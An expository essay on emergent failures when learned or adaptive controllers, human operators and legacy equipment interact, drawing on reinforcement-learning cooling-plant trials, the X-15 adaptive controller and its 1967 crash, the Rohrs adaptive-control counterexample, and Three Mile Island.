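# Emergent failures where learned controllers, human operators and older equipment work together

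## How three sound parts can make a failing system

A learned controller is a system that chooses its actions by rules fitted to data or adjusted through experience, rather than by rules that someone wrote out in full. Such controllers rarely work alone. An operator, on site or remote, supervises or assists the controller and can usually override it. Both work with legacy equipment: machines, software, infrastructure and procedures that predate the controller and were not designed for it. Sometimes all three do what they should and the result is still an accident. Such failures have occurred in aircraft, power grids and share trading, and more recently in driverless taxis, but how they arise is easiest to follow in the plant that cools a large building.

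### The cooling plant

A plant of this sort pumps cold water around the building. The water picks up heat from the air and returns warm to the chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, while cooling towers outside shed the heat. The computer that runs the equipment, called the building management system, traditionally follows a hand-written program known as the sequence of operations. This program starts and stops each machine and gives it setpoints, which are targets such as chilled water at 45°F (about 7°C). A small controller in each machine works to hold them.

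*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two plants where DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane let a learned controller choose the setpoints instead. In reinforcement learning, software improves its choices using the measured results of earlier ones. Every five minutes the controller took in 50 sensor measurements, generated around 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, and used neural networks to predict the energy use and temperatures each would produce. It discarded those that looked likely to break a limit. About 95% of the time it then sent the plant the combination with the best energy score, and otherwise it tried a promising but less certain one to gather data. For three months at each site, control alternated daily between the new controller and the old program. The new controller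 cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that these were two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

The plant is full of feedback loops, in which an action changes a measurement that then shapes the next action. For example, when the controller lowers a setpoint, the water cools, the thermometer reading drops, and the next choice is based on the new reading. A textbook page at Caltech describes the general form as two or more systems connected so that each influences the other.

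Coupling is how quickly and directly a change in one part forces a change in another, and tight coupling leaves little time or slack. In these plants the water flow met a new setpoint within about five minutes. The number of running chillers changed more slowly, because one rule kept chillers from switching on and off more than once in two hours. Interactive complexity is a separate property that describes how many unplanned ways the parts can affect one another.

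The fallback is what the system does when the learned controller is unsure, wrong or switched off. In both plants, the old sequence of operations ran by default, and the learned controller took over only when an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the old sequence automatically if the controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or produced no action. Staff on either side could also disable the controller by hand if its recommendations made them uneasy. A fallback that works for one machine may not work when many machines use it at once. During a San Francisco blackout, for example, robotaxis stopped in the streets.

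Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a learned component was trained on and those it meets in use. Chillers lose efficiency over months and years as scale and dirt build up, then regain it at once when someone cleans them. Temperature sensors drift, then jump when a technician recalibrates them. Luo and colleagues also found an odder form of the problem, caused by the legacy equipment itself. The old program followed fixed rules, so its records repeated many of the same settings. Models trained on those records learned to ignore the settings and predict energy use from the state of the plant alone. Their predictions matched the old data well but were of little use for choosing between actions. The team discarded the old program's data, although there was about ten times as much of it as of the data they kept.

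In the trials, a thermometer inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the master thermometer on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The controller learned to compensate by setting the chiller to 47°F, so the water arrived at 45°F by the master reading. If a technician then corrected the faulty thermometer, the next setting of 47°F would produce water at 47°F, two degrees over the limit, and the error would last until the controller had retrained on enough new data or the fallback tripped. Luo and colleagues report no such episode. If it happened, the technician would have done a proper repair, the thermometer would be more accurate than before, and the controller would be applying a correction that had worked the previous day.

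### Failure without a failed part

An emergent failure is harmful behaviour of a whole system that comes from how its parts interact, and nobody can find it by checking each part alone. It is usually contrasted with component failure, in which a part breaks, such as when a pump seizes, a sensor stops working or a program crashes.

The distinction between a failing part and a failing system depends on what counts as failing. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2012) takes the standard engineering view that a part fails when it does not perform its intended function, as defined by its requirements. If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, the brakes have not failed. Her main example of an accident without a failed part is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs and software both met their specifications. As the spacecraft descended, its legs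 deployed and generated brief spurious signals, as expected. Under the software's requirements, such signals meant touchdown, so the software shut off the descent engines and the spacecraft crashed.

Somebody did make a mistake in the requirements, as Leveson acknowledges, and she places the error in the design of the system as a whole. If the specification had told the software to ignore leg signals high above the surface, the same shutdown would have been an ordinary software failure. The distinction between the two kinds of accident therefore depends on what the specification says. It still matters because the remedies differ. A backup pump protects against the first one seizing, but a second copy of the lander's software, written to the same requirements, would also have shut off the engines.

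The cooling trials produced a mild failure of this type. Facility managers and engineers set 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on the resulting readings. The managers had never had to state their limits so rigorously, and the limits sometimes conflicted, leaving the controller no permitted action. The fallback existed for such cases. The engineers found the conflict only by tracing how the limits combined.

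Operator error is harder to isolate, partly because investigators blame it so readily. Leveson notes that people still commonly blame pilots for 70% to 80% of aircraft accidents, and she gives several reasons to distrust such figures. Reports mention operators' actions that made matters worse but seldom those that prevented an accident. Operators often have to intervene at the system's limits, in situations that neither the designer nor the training anticipated. Investigators tracing a chain of events also find it convenient to stop at a human action, because a design flaw is not an event and leaves nothing in the log just before the crash.

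Operators do sometimes make errors, such as sleeping through an alarm. *The Missing Variable* (2025), a paper on evaluating the risks of AI systems in use, describes a less clear case in which a minor sensor glitch affects an AI system's output, the operator already has slight doubts about the system, and together these lead the operator to ignore a critical warning. A fair test is whether the operator's action was reasonable given their training and the information on the screen. If it was, calling it an error explains very little.

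### Two corrections and a late reading

A small calculation shows the whole effect. Let x be the gap between the water temperature and its target, and let time run in steps of five minutes. A controller looks up the gap on a sensor and removes a fixed share of it. An operator at the console has learned to do the same by hand. The sensor is old, and its readings arrive d steps late. The gap then follows

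x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

where k is the total correction, the controller's share plus the operator's.

With a delay of one step (d = 1), the gap dies away for any k between 0 and 1. If either the controller or the operator acts alone and corrects by 0.6, the system is stable. If both correct by 0.6 using the same late reading, k is 1.2, which is outside that range. Each case in the table starts with a gap of one degree that has just appeared, so x(0) = 1 and x(−1) = 0.

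| Step t | Both act, late sensor (k = 1.2, d = 1) | One acts, late sensor (k = 0.6, d = 1) | Both act, prompt sensor (k = 1.2, d = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −1.40 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −1.16 | −0.44 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.52 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 1.91 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 1.29 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −1.01 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
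| 9 | −2.55 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −1.34 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

The problem starts at step 2, when the water is already 0.20 degrees too cold but the console still shows the previous step's reading, a full degree too warm. The controller and operator together lower the temperature by another 1.2 degrees, which leaves the water 1.40 degrees too cold. They correct that using late readings too, and each swing is larger than the one before.

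The rate of growth follows from trying a solution of the form x(t) = zᵗ. Substituting it into the equation with d = 1 gives z² − z + k = 0. When k is above 1/4 the two roots are a pair of complex numbers, which means that the gap oscillates. The product of the roots is k, so each has size √k, and that is the factor by which the oscillation grows or shrinks at each step. For k = 0.6 the factor is about 0.775, and the swings fade. For k = 1.2 it is about 1.095: the oscillation grows by 9.5% a step and doubles in roughly 40 minutes. (Individual entries in the table jump about more than that, because they fall at different points of the swing.)

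Changing any one of the three parts stops the failure. Removing either the operator or the controller lowers k to 0.6, so the middle column applies. With a prompt sensor in place of the late one, the full correction of 1.2 overshoots a little and settles within a few steps. An investigator who suspects one part can therefore remove or replace it, see the plant settle, and conclude that this part was the cause, even though changing either of the others would also have stopped the failure.

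The exact limit for any delay is an old result, which Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, credits to Levin and May and to Kuruklis. In the notation of the cooling example, the gap dies away exactly when k is above 0 and below 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). So k must stay below 2 with no delay, 1 with one step, about 0.62 with two and about 0.45 with three. At three steps of delay the controller would be unstable by itself, and an ordinary test with that sensor would reveal it. The problem is harder to catch at a moderate delay, because each corrector passes its test with the sensor attached but the two together do not.

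In real plants, people do not correct by a constant fraction, and valves reach their stops, so no oscillation grows forever. The trials that Luo and colleagues ran also avoided this problem. The operator's switch gave the setpoints to either the learned controller or the old program, so their corrections were never added together. Many other systems, however, let a person and a machine act on the same quantity at the same time.

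### In what sense emergent

It may seem odd to call the oscillation emergent if three lines of algebra predict it. In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) distinguishes two senses of the word. In strong emergence, the whole has causal powers that do not come from the workings of its parts, an idea Bedau finds "uncomfortably like magic". In weak emergence, everything about the whole follows from the parts and the outside conditions, "but only by simulation". His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive. The rule takes a sentence or two to state, but the only known way to find out whether a certain pattern of five cells keeps growing is to run the game.

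The cooling example does not count as emergent under that strict test, because the algebra is a shortcut. Bedau's test concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Safety engineers worry more about what a competent person will miss when checking the parts one at a time. They call a failure "emergent" when it is hard to foresee from the parts, even though it can be explained. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the study of older disasters to AI, comes close to this when it defines an emergent property as one that is simple to describe for the whole system and needlessly complicated to describe for its components. The oscillation fits this definition well. For the whole plant, the condition is that total correction stays below 1. A requirement on the controller alone would have to include how hard some future operator will correct and how late the readings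 will be.

### Automation that never learned

The controller enters the equation only as the number 0.6. The plant will oscillate whether an engineer programmed that number in 1970 or a neural network recently learned something equivalent. Accidents with hand-written automation, such as the Mars Polar Lander's software, are therefore good evidence about how these failures arise, and investigators have studied them most thoroughly. The record for newer systems is thinner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends assessing emergent risks that evaluations of individual systems might miss, and adds that such audits are still uncommon in AI.

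The older cases don't cover corrections that change through retraining. An engineer can read a hand-written correction, and it stays the same until somebody edits it. The controller in the cooling trials chose its actions using ten neural networks that were retrained every day, so the staff had to measure its effective correction, and a measurement taken on Monday might no longer hold on Friday.

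## Self-adjusting flight controllers and their pilots, 1959 to 1985

In the late 1950s, well before neural networks that retrain overnight, the US Air Force paid for flight controllers that adjusted themselves in the air. The best documented of them, the MH-96, flew on one of the three X-15 rocket planes from December 1961 until November 1967, when the aircraft broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. Engineers have disagreed about how much the controller contributed to the accident, and in the 1980s control theorists had a related dispute about whether controllers of this general kind were safe to use at all.

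### Why one setting was not enough

An aircraft's damping system measures how fast the aircraft rotates and moves the control surfaces to oppose any rotation the pilot did not command. Its gain is how far the surfaces move for each degree per second of rotation. The right gain depends on dynamic pressure, the push of the oncoming air, which rises with speed and air density. A tail surface has little to push against in thin air, so the gain must be high. In dense air, the same gain turns the aircraft too hard and the corrections overshoot.

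This problem was extreme in the X-15. A B-52 released it at about 45,000 feet, its rocket could carry it above 350,000 feet, and it glided back to land after a flight of about 12 minutes. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), dynamic pressure ranged from almost nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot. On the first two X-15s, the pilot selected the gains. Designers can also tie the gain to measured speed and height, but this requires reliable air sensors and good advance knowledge of how the aircraft will respond. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings based on the aircraft's measured response in flight.

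### How the MH-96 found its gain

The MH-96 counts as a learned controller only in a narrow sense. Engineers at Minneapolis-Honeywell wrote all its rules, and the controller adjusted only three numbers in flight, one gain for each axis of rotation.

The MH-96 treated the pilot's stick movements as commands for a rate of rotation. A small circuit calculated how an ideal X-15 would build up to that rate, with a time constant of half a second in pitch (nose up or down) and a third of a second in roll. The controller multiplied the difference between this ideal rate and the measured one by the gain, and used the result to move the tail surfaces. A higher gain made the real aircraft follow the ideal one more closely.

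Every such loop has a critical gain, beyond which its swings grow, as in the cooling plant with the late sensor. The MH-96 was designed to run at that edge. It raised the gain until the loop began to tremble slightly, then adjusted it to keep the tremble small. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, a 2008 reconstruction, write the quantity that drives the gain as

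y = |filtered control signal| − threshold

where the filter passes only the frequencies at which instability should appear. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when it is negative. The tremble is a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation that a system with limits or other non-linearities settles into. As long as it stayed small, it did no harm and told the MH-96 where the edge was.

At the top of a flight the air was too thin for the tail to work, so small rockets called reaction controls turned the aircraft instead. In the other X-15s the pilot fired them with a separate stick on his left. The MH-96 engaged them automatically when its gain was high, a sign of thin air, so the pilot could fly the whole mission with the right-hand stick. Early on, a sharp movement of the stick at high altitude could lower the gain enough to disengage the rockets for a moment, so engineers added a filter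 and changed the engagement rule.

Pilots rated the MH-96 clearly better than the fixed-gain system in thin air and about the same elsewhere. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, also describe some unease. The controller held the aircraft's attitude so firmly that pilots lost the usual signs of falling speed, a dropping nose and a change in the feel of the stick. The aircraft felt solid until the pilot lost control. New pilots sometimes felt that the system was doing the flying. Pilots also knew that the gain was often not where it should be, though they usually could not tell when. Thompson and Welsh confirm that operating away from the critical gain was "the rule rather than the exception".

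### Old linkages, slow actuators and pilots

Engineers tried the same idea on an F-101 fighter before connecting the MH-96 to a full-size working copy of the X-15's controls. The X-15's mechanical linkages had much more slack than the F-101's. Until a disturbance was large enough to take up the slack, the control loop was effectively open, so no tremble appeared and the gain drifted up past its critical value. When the aircraft then came down into denser air, the control surfaces shook hard enough to move the stick in the pilot's hand.

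A second problem was that the tail structure could resonate, and the MH-96's high gains would have amplified the resonance. Engineers added a deep notch filter to block a narrow band of frequencies, but it also delayed the signals it let through, which produced limit cycles. They compromised on a shallower filter and a lower range of gains.

The actuators could move the X-15's control surfaces at no more than 26 degrees per second, according to the 1971 report. To swing a surface through ±A degrees f times a second, an actuator must reach 2πfA degrees per second. The actuators could follow a smooth command only up to about ±8 degrees at one swing every two seconds, and only up to about ±4 degrees at one swing a second. When a command requires a higher speed, the surface moves at its top speed and arrives late, so the rate limit adds delay when the corrections are largest.

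A pilot can complete the same kind of loop by hand. In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's response, and each correction helps drive the next swing. Klyde, McRuer and Myers (1995), in *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory*, attribute it to the interaction of pilot and aircraft, although the name seems to blame the pilot. It typically starts when a task demands tight control. The X-15 had one while flaring to land on its first free flight, in June 1959, with no adaptive controller aboard. Klyde and colleagues use that landing to analyse rate limits. In April 1992 another such oscillation ended with a prototype YF-22 fighter on its belly on the runway at Edwards Air Force Base, though the pilot survived.

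These oscillations are hard to predict because pilots change how they fly as the aircraft's response changes. A foreword to the 1995 report adds that the military standard of the day covered several contributing features, such as delay and an oversensitive stick, only one at a time. An aircraft could therefore meet each requirement and still oscillate.

The MH-96 had all these difficulties. Engineers had installed it in series with the older mechanical controls, so a pilot could command more movement through the linkage than the electronics could handle. The X-15 also used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, and if pitch commands had them moving as fast as they could, the pilot lost roll control. NASA records this on two flights before the fatal one, and both times the pilot got roll control back. In the example NASA describes, the pilot made a fairly modest pitch command with some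 roll. The pitch gain was already far above critical, and the actuators hit their rate limit. The signals were so large that they saturated the electronics and masked the tremble the gain changer was meant to detect. The gain changer therefore raised the gain further, and the oscillation grew until the rate limit alone sustained it.

### Flight 3-65

On 15 November 1967 Adams took the X-15-3 on its 65th flight. He was to climb to about 250,000 feet, with several experiments on the way. One used a moving probe in a pod on the right wingtip, which nobody had operated on a high-altitude flight before. Managers did not require environmental tests for experimental equipment they did not consider critical to flight. The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a NASA review by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

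The B-52 released the aircraft at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The data reaching the ground immediately became noisy. Thompson and Welsh explain that the noise also reached the MH-96, which cut its gains as it would for a real oscillation. The gain engaged the reaction controls, so they now worked only intermittently.

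At 10:31:28 Adams reported warning lights for the computer and instruments of his inertial system, which supplied attitude, speed and height. Six seconds later, with the lights still on, he switched more of his displays to data from that system. He also switched his main attitude instrument to the precision mode needed for an experiment, in which a bar that normally showed heading or sideslip error showed roll instead. He then rocked the wings for another experiment and banked further than planned, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. One person on the ground saw unusually large control movements and told the flight controller, who was in radio contact with Adams, that the pilot had a control problem.

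Adams reported at 10:32:28 that he had lost his pitch and roll dampers. Fifteen seconds later, ground control told him, "You are looking real good, right on the heading, Mike." The aircraft was following the planned track, but its nose was pointing in a different direction. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the accident board later recommended a heading indicator for the control room.

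At 10:33:05 Adams took the left-hand stick to fire the reaction controls directly. He was supposed to disengage the MH-96 first, and the evidence indicates that he forgot. He also appears to have flown by the bar as if it still showed heading, an error now known as mode confusion, and he did not correct the drift. Ground control told him at 10:33:25 that he was a little high but in "real good shape". Fourteen seconds later he said the controls seemed "squirrelly", and at 10:34:01 he said he was in a spin. Two seconds after that, ground control's next call was about putting away an experiment and turning on a camera.

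After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin into a steep inverted dive. Seven seconds later, at 10:34:37, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, driving the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

The flight was not strictly an emergent failure, because a part malfunctioned. But the arcing had stopped 44 seconds before the final oscillation, and by then it had affected the gains, the displays and the pilot's sense of where he was pointing. The original board suspected that vertigo had contributed. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experiments. They judge that he had no reliable control during the arcing and probably could not recognise the problem, and that the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control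 had called it off when the signs appeared. They also think that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented the final oscillation. Adams forgot a required step, but he had a very heavy workload, and people with better information were telling him that all was well.

### Two reconstructions

The spin and the later limit cycle need separate explanations, and some of the disagreement comes from treating them as one event.

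Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft's full motion with a version of the MH-96 rebuilt from published descriptions. They represented the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees in heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and entered a spinning dive, while the adaptive gain went into a limit cycle. They concluded that the MH-96 was not flexible enough to handle the sudden change. Their redesign combines a conventional controller, whose settings follow a schedule, with an adaptive part that has a stability proof. It also calculates how much of the error comes from a surface reaching the end of its travel, and adapts only to the rest. Given the same fault, the redesigned controller recovered and completed the manoeuvre, and they concluded that with such a controller every X-15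 flight would have ended safely. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), a longer version of the paper, develops the design further.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The simulation shows one way the aircraft could have been lost. It replaced the pilot with a standard control formula that held speed and height to a plan, so it could not reproduce a pilot misreading an instrument or switching to a second stick. Unlike the real aircraft, the simulated one kept its wing-rocking within limits and never came out of its spin. The model limits the control surfaces to 30 degrees of movement either way, but the description gives no limit on how fast they can move, and the real surfaces reached that limit in the final dive. Dydek and colleagues also worked from the radio transcript because they believed that no recorded flight data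 were available, although Thompson and Welsh had published a time history of the flight.

NASA engineers re-examined the accident in 2014. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, sought to determine how the aircraft's systems had failed and how they had interacted with the people involved. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, used reconstructed flight data and a simulation of the control system. They describe electrical, flight-control and instrument failures that acted together and shaped the pilot's decisions, and they also fault the design of the pilot-machine interface.

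The cause of the final oscillation is less settled. Barshi and colleagues attribute it to the MH-96, which was known to limit cycle when its gain was at or near the maximum. NASA's 1971 report links the last flight to earlier episodes in which saturation led the gain changer to raise the gain, which would make the adaptation part of the cause. Filter delay is another possible explanation, since the notch filter had already produced limit cycles during development. If that delay was enough at high gain, a controller with the same filter and a fixed high gain could also have broken the aircraft, and a better rule for adjusting the gain, which Dydek and colleagues offer, would not have removed the fault. Freezing the gain in a faithful simulation just before the final oscillation would help distinguish the two explanations. If the control surfaces still ran away, the gain level and filter delay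 would be enough to explain it. The NASA reviews give a more convincing account of the earlier loss of control, since they use the recordings and include the displays and radio calls.

### The Rohrs counterexample

The MH-96 had no mathematical guarantee of stability. By around 1980 theorists had proved that several newer adaptive controllers would always settle if the designer knew the basic form of the process being controlled. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) challenged that condition. Real processes always have some fast behaviour that the designer's model leaves out, and sensors always pick up some disturbance. The paper concluded that none of the algorithms it considered could be used with confidence in practice, and a journal version followed in 1985.

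Its example is small enough to work through. The designer believes that the process is 2/(s+1), which is control notation for something that settles at twice its input with a time constant of one second. The real process also includes

229/(s² + 30s + 229)

which leaves slow signals almost unchanged and reacts within about a fifteenth of a second. A designer who tested the process with slow inputs would barely notice it.

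The controller is meant to make the output y follow a reference model, 3/(s+3), which responds to the command r three times as fast as the process would alone. It sets the input to u = k·r − K·y, where K is the feedback gain. If the designer's model were complete, the loop's characteristic equation would be s + 1 + 2K = 0. Its only root is −(1 + 2K), so the loop would be stable for every positive K, and k = 1.5 with K = 1 would match the reference model exactly.

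With the neglected part included, the equation becomes

(s + 1)(s² + 30s + 229) + 458K = s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K = 0

By Routh's test, a loop with characteristic polynomial s³ + as² + bs + c and positive coefficients is stable exactly when ab > c. Here that means 31 × 259 > 229 + 458K, or K < 7,800/458, about 17.0. The designer's model does not include this limit on the gain. At the limit, the loop oscillates at √259, or about 16.1 radians per second.

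A ceiling of 17 seems comfortable when the intended gain is 1. But the adaptive rule changes K continually. With the adaptation speed set to one, as in the simulations,

dK/dt = y·(y − yₘ)

where y is the measured output and yₘ is the output of the reference model. Suppose the command is zero, so that yₘ is zero too. The right-hand side is then y², which is never negative, and K can only rise. A steady disturbance d, such as a sensor offset, keeps the reading from reaching zero. Feedback reduces the offset to d/(1 + 2K), so

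dK/dt = d²/(1 + 2K)²

K rises more and more slowly but never stops. Starting from 0.65, the value in the simulations, it reaches 17 after roughly 7,200/d² seconds, which is about 13 minutes for d = 3 and a little over eight days for d = 0.1. For nearly all of that time, the output looks calm and gets closer to its target while the controller moves towards the point where it will fail.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated this case with d = 3, and K increased until the loop went unstable. The loop failed faster when the command contained a wave at 16.1 radians per second, which made the adjustable settings and the output grow steadily even though K was still well inside its stable range. A slightly larger wave at 8 radians per second did not have this effect. The paper also corrects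 the 1982 simulations, which had shown disturbances of a few millionths making the loop fail in a short run. Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotovic had found errors in those simulations, and the new runs mostly used disturbances between 0.1 and 3. Rohrs and colleagues kept their main claim that a smaller disturbance takes longer but still makes the loop fail if it persists.

### Replies and remedies

Karl Johan Åström, whose self-tuning regulator was among the algorithms under attack, answered in 1983 that the examples gave the controller too little to learn from. The equations support this for a constant command. The output settles at 2k/(1 + 2K) times the command, so it matches the target whenever k = K + 0.5. The pair K = 1, k = 1.5 satisfies this, and so does K = 20, k = 20.5, which is unstable. The steady data are the same for both pairs, and a small disturbance can push the settings along the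 line from one towards the other. A more varied command would determine both K and k. This explains the drift but only partly answers the objection, since many processes spend most of their time holding a constant value, and deliberately varying the command disturbs the value the controller is meant to keep steady.

The same lack of information produces bursting, in which a controller runs quietly for a long time while its settings drift, and then the loop oscillates violently. The oscillation supplies enough information to bring the settings back to good values, and the loop runs quietly again until the next burst. An operator who checks the plant between bursts sees a controller that appears to be working well.

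Anderson (2005) reviews several such episodes in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* and says that practitioners' distrust was warranted, though he describes the Rohrs example as having "attempted to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms". He also argues that a model fitted to a plant under one controller may be valid only for a limited range of other controllers. If the adaptation then changes the controller substantially, it relies on the model outside that range. The old program's records from the cooling plants had a similar weakness.

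The remedies mostly restrain the adaptation. A dead zone stops it when the error is no larger than the expected disturbance, which requires a reliable estimate of that disturbance. A hard cap on K works if the designer knows roughly where the ceiling is. Leakage, which Petros Ioannou and Kokotovic developed in the same years, steadily pulls the settings back towards chosen values. In the example above, it changes the rule to dK/dt = y² − σK, and with d = 3 and σ = 0.1 the gain stops at 2.5 instead of climbing to 17. However, K also leaks away when nothing is wrong. If a process is unstable without feedback, as some fighter aircraft are, the gain could leak down until the loop begins to diverge and adaptation raises it again, which also produces bursts. Anderson also discusses multiple-model adaptive control, in which the designer prepares several models of the plant, each with its own controller,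 and the system switches to the controller whose model best fits the recent data.

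## Operators of automated plants and cockpits, 1979 to 1996

Engineers who automated power stations and cockpits often saw the operator as the weak point. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the view that people are unreliable and inefficient, so a design should do without them. In practice, crews stayed to watch the machines do most of the work and to step in when something went wrong. Neither of the two accidents below involved a learned controller.

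### The valve light at Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the turbine at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut down, and pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. A relief valve opened as designed at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates this pressure. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

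The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that a light in the control room had misled the operators. The light showed only that a signal to close had been sent to a valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

The water level in the pressurizer also misled the operators. A high level normally means that the system holds plenty of water. But with a valve stuck open at the top of the tank, the pressure dropped, water boiled elsewhere in the circuit, and the steam pushed water up into the tank. The level therefore rose while the reactor was losing coolant. The operators had learned to hold the level steady and never let the tank fill, because a full tank cannot cushion changes in pressure. When the emergency pumps started automatically, the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. According to the President's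 Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the core would have escaped damage if they had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck.

More than 100 control room alarms went off early in the Three Mile Island accident. The operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind. A shift supervisor testified to the President's Commission on the accident that at least 52 alarms were always lit, even on ordinary days. Closed valves also blocked the emergency water supply to the steam generators for the first eight minutes. According to an account published by the American Institute of Physics, a yellow maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have revealed this. Nobody knows why the operator missed the other light.

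The operators' decision to cut the flow was reasonable given their training and instruments. The Commission, however, found that they had made improper decisions and had not heeded other indications, though it also called their training deficient. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not mention that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed a second valve, the block valve. Supervisors and engineers who took charge later also had trouble working out what was happening.

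*Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixing interfaces of this kind with switches and buttons that physically move to show what the automation has done. At Three Mile Island, such a switch would have helped only if a sensor on the valve had driven it, because a switch driven by the signal sent to the valve would have been as wrong as the indicator light.

The accident began with a broken valve, so it was not purely an emergent failure. A similar event had occurred in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The water level rose, the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at only 9% power, and someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in a memo that the same event at full power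 could well have uncovered the core. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority also identified the problem. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator passed the warning on to the companies running the plants.

### Normal accidents and their critics

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow concludes from Three Mile Island that a system with both high interactive complexity and tight coupling will sooner or later have a serious accident, however good its staff are. Small things go wrong in any large plant all the time. A valve sticks, or someone hangs a tag over a light, and usually the fault does no harm alone. In a plant with high interactive complexity, though, a few of these faults can combine in a way that nobody planned for and that the people on duty cannot understand as it happens. If the plant is also tightly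 coupled, the trouble spreads before they have worked it out. Perrow calls such accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

Neither complexity nor tight coupling is enough alone. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in a few visible ways. A university is full of unplanned interactions, but people have weeks to sort out a timetable mistake. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought that these properties required opposite kinds of management. Operators need freedom to improvise when a system is complex, but tight coupling leaves them no time to do so and therefore requires strict central rules. Extra safety devices do not necessarily help, since each one adds more interactions.

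The theory is difficult to test because Perrow placed industries on his two scales by judgement, and because "sooner or later" allows for a very long period without an accident. His leading example also fits only partly, since at least three people had understood the dangerous combination of rising level and falling pressure before the accident. Davis-Besse had already had the incident, which makes it less convincing to argue in Perrow's defence that engineers write many warnings and that this one stands out only in hindsight.

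A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. They spent long periods with the crews of US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic controllers and the staff of electric utilities, all of whom ran complex, tightly coupled systems with few serious accidents. On a carrier, decisions in a crisis passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank, and even junior sailors could stop flight operations if they saw a danger. People checked one another's work, trained constantly and reported their own mistakes. This is evidence against Perrow's claim that an organisation cannot combine strict rules with local judgement, but weaker evidence that such organisations can avoid disaster indefinitely, since the group chose them for their good records.

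The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, so if the Berkeley group's ideas worked anywhere, they should have worked there. Sagan found a long series of near-disasters, some involving the safety measures themselves. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, the site of an early-warning radar. The bomber was there partly to monitor the radar, so that commanders could tell a breakdown from an attack. If it had crashed into the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as they would have in an attack.

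Sagan judged that Perrow's theory explained this record better. However, no false alarm had started a war, and the Berkeley group could count many of his near-disasters as recoveries. The dispute is partly about whether a near miss counts as a failure or a recovery. The carrier crews also did the difficult work by hand every day, an advantage that many operators of automated systems lack.

### What automation leaves the operator

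Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation deprives operators of practice and yet requires more skill of them. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the automation and take over if it goes wrong. A takeover usually means that something unusual has happened to the plant, so it requires more skill than ordinary work.

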